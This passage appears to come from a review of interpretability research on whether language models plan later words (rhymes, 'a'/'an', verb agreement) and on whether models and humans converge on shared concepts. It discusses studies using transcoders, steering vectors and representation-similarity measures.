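feature activations = *f*(*W*₁ × input + *b*₁)

approximate update = *W*₂ × feature activations + *b*₂

The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the vectors *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from training. In these transcoders, the function *f* turns negative numbers into zeros.

A feature circuit is a map of how the active features affect one another, and the next token, in one particular text. To make it, researchers put transcoders in place of the model's feed-forward steps and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong on that text. They also fix the attention weights at the values the model used. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

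contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

For example, if an "accountant" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "an", it would contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature. The researchers discard the weakest connections and group features with similar labels.

The map describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the same features in the original model. They set a feature to zero, to a negative value or to several times its usual value, calculate how this changes the update, and add the difference to the layer's output. Because the attention weights are fixed, the map can't show why a model attended to one earlier word rather than another.

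### A couplet by Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The feature circuit for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they had set out to show that the model did not plan.

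When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The comparison in the original line suits an animal but not a habit. The same "rabbit" features were part of the circuit for the word "like", where they promoted features that are active before comparisons. The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to it, which is called backward planning.

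The researchers also injected words by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". These lines still made sense, but the injected word overrode the rhyme. One of the "rabbit" lines ended in "hare", which suggests that the injected features carry some of the word's meaning as well as its form.

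For the carrot couplet, the researchers also changed the features at other positions. Only changes at the line break had any effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words it plans. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample. The study is good evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't establish how often models do so. Outside researchers can't repeat the study on the same model because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

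### Articles and verbs that depend on a later word

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for both forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write it, and backward planning. In one task, the models completed descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an".

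The set had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, and 105 of them needed "an". All five models wrote "a" for more than 80% of the descriptions that needed it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, and the other two were in between.

The circuits contained features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", which activated other features that promoted "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero in cases the models had got right, which made "an" less likely where it was correct. In cases the models had got wrong, they raised the noun features to five times their usual value, which made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on descriptions that needed "a". Boosting random features did not help.

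The difference between the two articles makes sense because "a" is much more common. A model can write "a" by default and needs information about the noun only when it should write "an" instead. So a correct "a" is poor evidence that a model has planned anything.

When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features but kept all the others fixed, "an" no longer became more likely, so much of the effect must pass through other features. This is evidence against the explanation that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen also think it unlikely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word that starts with "an", because a similar mechanism appeared in a task with verbs.

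In that task, a model read, for example, that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them left. It then had to continue "Now there" with "is" if 1 remained or "are" if more did, followed by the number. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller models often wrote "are" when the answer was 1, even though they could do the arithmetic, and some then wrote "there are 1 dog". Suppressing features for the number made "is" less likely when it was correct.

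Results were mixed in two other languages. In Spanish, the article depends on the noun's gender, and no model wrote the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The interventions had little effect there because few noun features were active. In Chinese, the measure word between a number and a noun depends on the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features between ten sentences, the weakest model changed to the new noun's measure word in about 20% of swaps and the strongest in 52%.

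### Rhymes in open models

Planning a single article is much easier than planning a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its circuits showed little preparation at the line break. Partway through the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copied information about the sound it had to match and used it to choose the last word.

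The researchers next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its sound and boosted those for another couplet's rhyme. In the two largest models, the second line switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is evidence that the models plan the rhyme's sound in advance, but not that they plan a specific word.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines. If the altered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after the altered line than after the original. With the new sound still boosted, the model was about equally successful after either line, so the changes to the words in between hadn't made the new rhyme easier to reach.

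Some circuits did contain a feature for a specific word a few words before the model wrote it, often for a stock phrase such as "in the night". Boosting the "night" feature in a children's story made the model write that a girl "saw a cat in the night", where it had originally written that she started to follow the cat. The effect was unreliable even in the largest model, where only 10% of attempts produced text that made sense, contained the word and had its preceding words adapted to fit it.

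Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for lines rhyming with "pain" − average for lines rhyming with "sick")

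They added this vector at a single position near the end of the first line and let the model write the second. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without steering. For example, after a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the house endured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line. A model then received only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had to add a word, with no indication that it should rhyme. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often.

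A line's topic could produce some of this effect. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, which makes "light" a natural ending for the second line whether or not the model plans the rhyme. Steering partly controls for this because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. But a vector averaged from lines ending in "night" and "light" may also partly encode their topics.

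Steering towards one particular word was less successful. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in a model with 9 billion parameters and 50 in one with 27 billion. The smaller open models seem to prepare a sound more than a particular word.

The same team steered models between pairs of answers to questions, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards a noun also shifted the choice between "a" and "an". This may not show backward planning, because the steering vector could carry an expectation of "an" as well as of the noun. A small experiment with numbers separated the two. On a question about losing 4 of 7 keys, steering Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 towards the answer 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the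 researchers only added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number itself as well as the verb on this question. Other questions rarely showed an effect this large.

### Improvised rhymes and planned code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter test on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They looked for features that promote a specific later word, then suppressed those features early in the text. They counted the result as planning only if the suppression changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word altogether. If the features mattered only immediately before the later word, they called it improvisation.

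Given the line about the carrot, Gemma 2 wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for the word's sound combined with features for compulsion. The phrase "had to grab it" had activated the compulsion features. A model can therefore produce a sensible rhyme for the same couplet without planning it the way Claude did.

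Gemma 2 did show planning when writing some short computer programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which meant writing a comma and then an instruction containing the number "1", because the programming language counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

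Of 60 programming tasks that Gemma 2 had solved, Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They could not clearly class the other 36 as either. In some, the later word was already in the prompt, so its features might have been active because the model had read it. In others, suppressing the features made the model produce nonsense, such as a long string of "the". A version of Gemma 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The researchers take this to mean that instruction training improves planning that already exists, but the planned tasks may have been harder.

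### Where a plan can be read and where it acts

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes and interventions at the same positions in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes predicted the rhyming word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it, and generally did better in larger models. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a count of common words did.

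To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of lines whose last words had similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one position in the first line with those from the second. In one successful case, the model followed the line ending in "fright" with "and hoped that someone would appear", where "appear" rhymes with "fear".

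In 13 of the 14 models, replacing the activations at the line break almost never changed the rhyme. In most of them, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line often did. These models seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word, although a probe can also find the rhyme at the line break.

Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was the exception. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word, but from about layer 30 of 62 it depended on the line break. Replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. This estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of lines. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within a layer. These heads copied the sound from the last word to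 the line break.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Test for planning | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change the features for a specific word at the line break | Plans words in about half of poems, and adapts the line to fit |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Change the rhyme, then see whether the altered line makes it easier to reach | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
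| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Change the rhyme, then see whether the line leads to it without the first line | Both kinds in all models, but weaker in small ones |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Suppress the features for a specific word | Improvises the carrot couplet |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Replace the activations at the line break | Only Gemma 3 with 27 billion uses the rhyme stored there |

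Part of the disagreement is about what a plan contains. Claude had features for "rabbit", while most of the open models had information only about a sound. A test for a specific word will miss a model that has prepared for any word ending in "-ain".

The position of the change matters even more. For most models, Maar and colleagues got the best results at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. A model is still processing that word there, so changing "brick" to "pain" may be much like having the model read "pain". It would then rhyme with "pain" whether it prepares the rhyme early or only looks back at the word when it reaches the end of the second line. Changes at the line break avoid this problem, but they miss any planning that draws directly on the last word, so finding no usable rhyme at the line break doesn't show that a model never plans.

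The two tests of backward planning also differ in what they can detect. Hanna and Ameisen kept boosting the new sound while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small benefit from the altered line. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test could detect even a slight effect. But it would also detect an effect if the rhyme had begun to influence the model's word choices only two or three words from the end. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme made a significant difference at only a few positions, usually late in the line.

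These results are consistent with each other if most open models store the required sound, use it near the end of the line, and rarely choose a specific word in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes does choose one in advance. Model size probably matters but can't fully explain the difference, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did.

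Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little incentive to plan backwards, because a model sees the correct earlier words even when its own guesses are wrong. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" in the text and can then predict "accountant". Models that learn from the results of their own complete answers must continue from any wrong article they write, so they may have more incentive to plan.

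### Expecting "an" without choosing a noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is also the one that DeLong and colleagues used to test readers in 2005, and that Nieuwland and colleagues used in their replication. In both people and models, a good estimate of the article might seem to require an expected noun. But the probability of "an" is a sum over everything that could follow it:

P("an") = Σ P("an" followed by *c*), summed over all possible continuations *c*

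Suppose that only three phrases could complete "Someone who handles financial records is":

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| a bookkeeper | 0.40 |
| an accountant | 0.35 |
| an auditor | 0.25 |

The probability of "an" is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, although the most likely single phrase begins with "a". A model that picked the most likely noun and then a matching article would write "a". A model that weighed all three phrases by their probability would favour "an". A third model might have no information about these nouns and have learned only that descriptions of financial jobs are more often followed by "an".

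The experiments on Qwen-3 count against the third explanation, at least for "an", because suppressing noun features made the article less likely. They don't show that the model had chosen one noun, since features for "accountant" and "auditor" could both have contributed. Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and it used "habit" when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature. This resembles the graded view of human prediction, in which context partly activates several words at once. Researchers could test whether a model chooses one noun or keeps several active by using descriptions like the one in the table, where the most likely noun doesn't take the most likely article.

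The cloze probability of "a" also sums over all the words that could follow it. So even if the N400 to "a" did shrink steadily as this probability rose, readers might be expecting "kite", expecting several nouns that take "a", or relying on how often "a" follows "fly". The article's probability alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Writing an article and reading one

The model experiments mostly concern writing, and the human ones concern reading. A writer can choose "an" to suit a noun they already have in mind. A reader who sees "an" learns something about a noun that another person has chosen, and may have to revise which noun they expect.

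Because a transformer processes an article in the same way whether the model or a person wrote it, researchers could give a model the sentences that people read, and look at its noun features:

1. Find features for the expected noun, such as "kite", that are active at "fly".
2. Add "a" in one copy of the text and "an" in another, and compare the same features after each article.
3. Check whether features for nouns that fit "an", such as "airplane", become stronger.
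4. Suppress the "kite" features at "fly" and see whether "an" becomes less surprising to the model.

If reading "an" weakened "kite" and strengthened "airplane", the article would have changed the model's expectation of the noun. "Kite" shouldn't disappear completely, since the sentence could continue with "an old kite". The fourth step would show whether the expected noun had made "an" surprising. Comparing the results with human N400s would be harder because the article has such a small effect on readers. Languages with grammatical gender might work better, if the model performs well in them.

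Hanna and Ameisen came close to this test when they gave models the wrong article and recorded the next word. Models above 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time after the right article. After the wrong one, the best models still produced it 30% to 40% of the time, sometimes writing "accountant" after "a". When given the wrong verb, the largest models often changed the number to agree with it, tending to write "1" after "is" when the answer was 3.

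Those results concern only the words the models wrote. A model could stop writing "accountant" after "a" because a late layer rules out nouns that begin with a vowel, while its "accountant" features stay as active as before.

### How far ahead people plan their speech

People also plan their speech, but how far ahead they plan varies. In a 2002 study cited by Maar and colleagues, Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets had people say the answers to sums as part of a sentence. Without a deadline, people took longer to start speaking when the sum was harder, but then spoke at their usual speed, which suggests that they had worked out the answer first. With a deadline, they started sooner and did some of the arithmetic while talking.

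A speaker can delay a sentence until the plan is ready. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can't do more before the first word of a line unless it writes extra tokens first. Even if a speaker and a model both represent the last word of a sentence early, they may have prepared it under quite different constraints.

None of the model studies includes people composing couplets. Researchers could give people the same opening lines, interrupt them partway through completing the couplets, and ask which ending they plan to use. This would at least show whether people tend to settle on a word, as Claude seems to with "rabbit", or keep only the rhyme in mind.

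### The features for planned words

Models appear to represent some planned words with at least some of the same features they use when they have read those words. Hanna and Ameisen report that their "accountant" features simply represent the word, and Lindsey and colleagues note that their "green" feature is active when "green" occurs in many kinds of text, even when misspelled.

Azizpour and colleagues looked for the same thing in the brain, and found that regressions fitted to activity after a word began hardly worked on activity from before it. This hints at a difference between humans and models, but the comparison is uneven because the participants were listening to stories and may not have been predicting the words at all, while the models were writing.

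The result for models also depends partly on how researchers search for plans. Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected features that promote the planned word or are most active in texts containing it. This method finds ordinary word features and tends to miss a plan stored in any other form. To test whether models also have a separate code for planned words, researchers would have to look for features that predict and affect a later word but stay inactive when the model reads that word.

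## Convergent representations and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A reader and a language model that both anticipate "kite" must each represent kites somehow. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, their representations are likely to be similar, because the world makes some concepts so useful that many kinds of mind arrive at them. But models learn from text that people wrote, so the similarity could also come from picking up human concepts from that text.

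### The hypothesis and its three parts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It starts from the idea that very little of the information about one part of the world is relevant to distant parts. For example, collisions among the enormous number of molecules in a box of gas soon scramble the details of where each one was and how fast it was moving. A few quantities, such as the gas's total energy and volume, are then enough to predict how it will affect anything outside the box. An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary of the information that is relevant far away.

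The hypothesis combines three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the full description contains everything that matters far away.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. The discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an early test on a simulated network of randomly connected variables. Two distant regions of the network contained 110 variables each, but the information connecting them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This result fits the first claim but doesn't test the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

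One commenter distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, people and AI systems will both find the single natural set of abstractions. In the weak version, there are several useful sets, but few enough that a capable system would probably learn ours among others. The commenter doubted the strong version because people with nearly identical brains develop different concepts. For instance, some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by the position of a third island relative to the stars. This island can be imaginary, and some anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge.

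Wentworth replied that a mind doesn't have to use every natural abstraction. People who have always lived near the equator may have no concept of snow, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they saw it. He also proposed that natural abstractions are separate, with no near-copies in between, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow have the same one. This would help explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples. If a missing concept doesn't count against the hypothesis, most evidence of cultural differences doesn't either, but the hypothesis also becomes harder to test.

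### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a result about when translation between two minds is certain to be possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a latent that she could work out from Bob's, whichever one he uses, as long as his explains everything that connects the two observables. She can be sure of this only if her own latent meets two conditions:

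- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, neither observable carries any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either portion reveals it. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by observing those in the other.

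The conditions are sufficient because a latent that Alice can read from either observable alone is something the observables share. Bob's latent has to explain everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use one of the observables as his latent. Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from that observable alone, and the same argument applies to the other observable.

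The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will give the same answer. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew only the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

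The theorem doesn't clearly apply to the expected word in the kite sentence. "Breezy" could lead to many topics, and "fly" might suggest a plane. Neither word alone determines "kite", so "kite" fails the redundancy condition for those two words. The colour of a real kite is a better candidate, because someone could work it out from almost any small patch of the cloth. People and models might therefore have translatable concepts of a kite's properties, even if nothing guarantees that their representations of the expected word are translatable.

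The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, which people and language models do only roughly. And it guarantees only that some function converts one latent into the other. That function could be a simple linear formula, like the one for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or it could be so complicated that no linear probe could find it. The latents must therefore share information, but they may encode it differently.

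### Convergence from similar pressures

A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, offers a less ambitious alternative, comparing concepts to body shapes in evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but look alike because both have to move quickly through water without wasting energy. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea but look nothing like sharks, partly because they have no backbone. Learners may likewise arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, goals and limits, and diverge when any of these differ.

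According to the essay, some concepts are probably more widely shared than others. Any learner in our universe has limited resources, and treating an apple as one object takes far fewer of them than tracking its atoms. Aliens would therefore probably have concepts of objects and arithmetic. If they lived at a human scale, they might also have concepts of containers and tools. They would probably need to study Earth or learn from human data to acquire the concepts of chairs, money and promises. The concept of a kite, which people make for fun, seems closer to that of a chair than to arithmetic.

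Image classifiers can match people's judgments only superficially. They usually agree with people about what a photograph shows, but changes a person would barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. For example, the changes that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes. The classifiers' closer agreement with people therefore depended on a particular training choice, and ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference.

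One reader replied that the two hypotheses may be closer than the essay suggests. If convergence requires only pressure to predict well and to save time and memory, nearly every mind faces that pressure, and the resulting concepts would deserve to be called natural. The disagreement is therefore about how much else learners must have in common. A match between two similar systems can't resolve it, because both hypotheses predict such a match.

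### Why prediction might force convergence

Some convergence should follow from prediction itself. Two pasts that lead to different futures require different predictions, so a perfect predictor has to tell them apart, even when they make the next word equally likely.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats the cycle forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can use the digits to narrow down the current position. The observer's belief state is the probability of each position, given the digits so far.

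If the first two digits are "01", the 1 can't be the random digit, because the random digit always follows the fixed 1. The next digit must therefore be random. If the first two digits are "10", it is equally likely that the 0 is random and the fixed 0 comes next, or that the 0 is fixed and the fixed 1 comes next.

| Digits so far | Belief about the next digit | Chance it is 0 | Chance the one after it is 0 |
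|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed 0, fixed 1 or random, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 01 | Certainly random | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | Fixed 0 or fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next digit, but different ones for the digit after that. A predictor that treated them as the same would do no worse at first, but would start making avoidable mistakes one step later. To stay accurate, the observer updates the belief after each digit:

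new belief in position *j* = Σ (old belief in position *i* × probability of producing the digit and moving from *i* to *j*) ÷ probability of the digit

The sum covers every old position *i*. In the word-by-word equivalent, two stories have both reached "She went outside to fly a", but one includes an earlier mention of a breeze and the other of an airfield. The probabilities for the next word should differ between them. Even if both continue with "little", the stories still have to remain distinct for the word after it.

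Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers learn belief states when their only task is to predict the next token. The first data source had three hidden states, and the correct beliefs about them formed a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. They used linear regression to predict these beliefs from the 64 numbers in the model's last layer, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed into the centre, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the regression.

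In a second test, the source produced two random digits and then a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. No single layer represented all of them, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95). They matched differences in next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the model had kept distinctions that matter only for later digits.

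These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 write 400,000 short documents while boosting one of eight unrelated features at every token. The features were arranged in an imaginary ring, and at each token the boosted feature had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the documents, without labels for which feature was boosted.

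A linear regression on the small model's activations identified the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the ring. The model's average activations for the eight features also contained a ring in the correct order, which fitted best out of 2,520 possible orderings. The correct order did not stand out in a model trained on similar text where the features changed in a random order.

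### What prediction leaves open

Belief states limit what information a good predictor can discard, but not how it must store that information. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the two-random-digit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training produced a linear code, but good prediction didn't require one. Two perfect predictors could therefore carry the same information about "kite" in very different codes.

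A transformer may not need to carry all the information forward, because its attention can return to "breezy" or "airfield" later. The mathematical argument applies most directly to recurrent networks, which have to pass everything they need from one step to the next. Shai and colleagues say the argument's implications for transformers are much less obvious. People also lack an exact record of earlier words, so they may have more reason than a transformer to form a general expectation early and hold on to it.

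Neither people nor models predict language perfectly. In a realistic setting, the full set of possible beliefs would have more dimensions than a model has numbers at each layer, so the model would have to compress them. The best way to compress them depends on which mistakes matter. A language model predicts less accurately if it doesn't retain an exact phrase that will appear again, while a reader can usually forget the wording as long as they remember what happened. A reader may also care whether the boy in the story is safe, even if this has little effect on the next-word probabilities. Differences in memory, data and goals could therefore lead people and models to keep different information, even when both predict well.

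### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a related claim, that as neural networks improve, their internal representations move towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

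"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which would make large networks less likely to develop needlessly different representations.

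A picture model and a text model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the picture model represented most similarly. They did the same for each caption in the text model, then counted how many of the ten matched:

mutual nearest-neighbour score = average number of shared neighbours ÷ number of neighbours in each list

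If a picture of a kite and its caption both have a balloon and a glider among their neighbours, the balloon and glider count as matches. The measure compares only which things the two models represent as similar, not the individual numbers in each model, so it doesn't depend on a flexible regression like those used with brain recordings.

Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

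"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares two arrangements of colours, one based on how often colours occur near each other in pictures and the other on language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly match a standard map of how people perceive colour. This is some of the best evidence that a human-like concept can come from data other than text. However, the pictures aren't independent of human perception, because people chose what to photograph and used cameras designed for human colour vision.

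Their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. But they acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a caption leaves out most of what an eclipse looks like. They found that more detailed captions made the models agree more, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

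### Which similarities hold up

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, some measures give higher scores to models with more numbers per layer, even when the numbers are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

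Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and calculating the same best score each time. They counted only scores well above the shuffled ones as similarity. After this correction, across 204 pairs of language and picture models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with picture models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities. With mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

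In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even that conclusion. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car might be the other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a picture model may find cars photographed from the same angle while a text model finds captions about the same make of car, so their neighbours don't match even though both choices are sensible.

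When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of picture models and pairs of text models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. The picture and text models still agreed when each list contained the nearest 1% of items, or 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it had measured agreement about broad categories.

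| Comparison of picture and text models | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours among about 1,000 items | Clear agreement, which rises as language models improve |
| Ten nearest neighbours among millions of items | Almost no agreement |
| Nearest 1% of items, in a collection of any size | Stable agreement |
| Overall pattern of similarities (CKA), corrected for model size | Much weaker link with ability |
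| Ranking of all the distances between items | 51% to 58% of the agreement between two picture models |

The last result comes from pictures with detailed captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Picture and text models also seem to share some finer structure, which complicates the claim that only broad categories match. Within single categories, their agreement on the ranking of distances was 77% to 85% as high as the agreement between two picture models.

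It is also unclear whether convergence is still increasing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with picture models had levelled off among recent ones when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, but was still rising somewhat when they used measures closer to next-word prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that the upward trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. They also found that picture and text models agree much less with each other than with models of their own kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that similarity measures give inconsistent results and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

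This evidence suggests, for example, that a picture model and a language model both place kites among flying things or toys. It doesn't show that they agree on whether a particular kite is more like a glider or a balloon. This broad agreement may still be relevant to human anticipation, since readers often seem to expect a general meaning instead of an exact word.

### Whether models and brains share the same things

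If networks are converging on the structure of reality, and brains represent that structure too, the representations that different models share should match the brain best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this testable by treating pictures, text and brain activity as three views of the same world. Whatever makes models more like each other should then make them more like brains.

Model size is one such factor, but studies disagree about whether larger models fit brain recordings better. Antonello and Huth found that the most generally useful representations also fit the brain best. This supports the hypothesis more directly, although it can't show that the representations fit best because they are shared. The main problem with using any of this evidence to support natural abstractions is that nearly all the models had also learned from human language.

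### The problem of shared text

Language models learn about kites from sentences by people who already have the concept. People and models are very different systems, but the fact that both anticipate "kite" is therefore weaker evidence that the concept is natural than it would be if they had discovered kites independently.

The commenter who distinguished the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis had raised a similar point in 2021. If a training set includes pictures with English captions, training a model to predict the captions encourages it to learn the concepts behind English words, whether or not those concepts are natural. Jerpelea's experiment is a clear example of structure that comes from text alone. Nothing in the world arranges those eight features in a ring, but the small model learned that arrangement because the model that wrote its training text had followed it.

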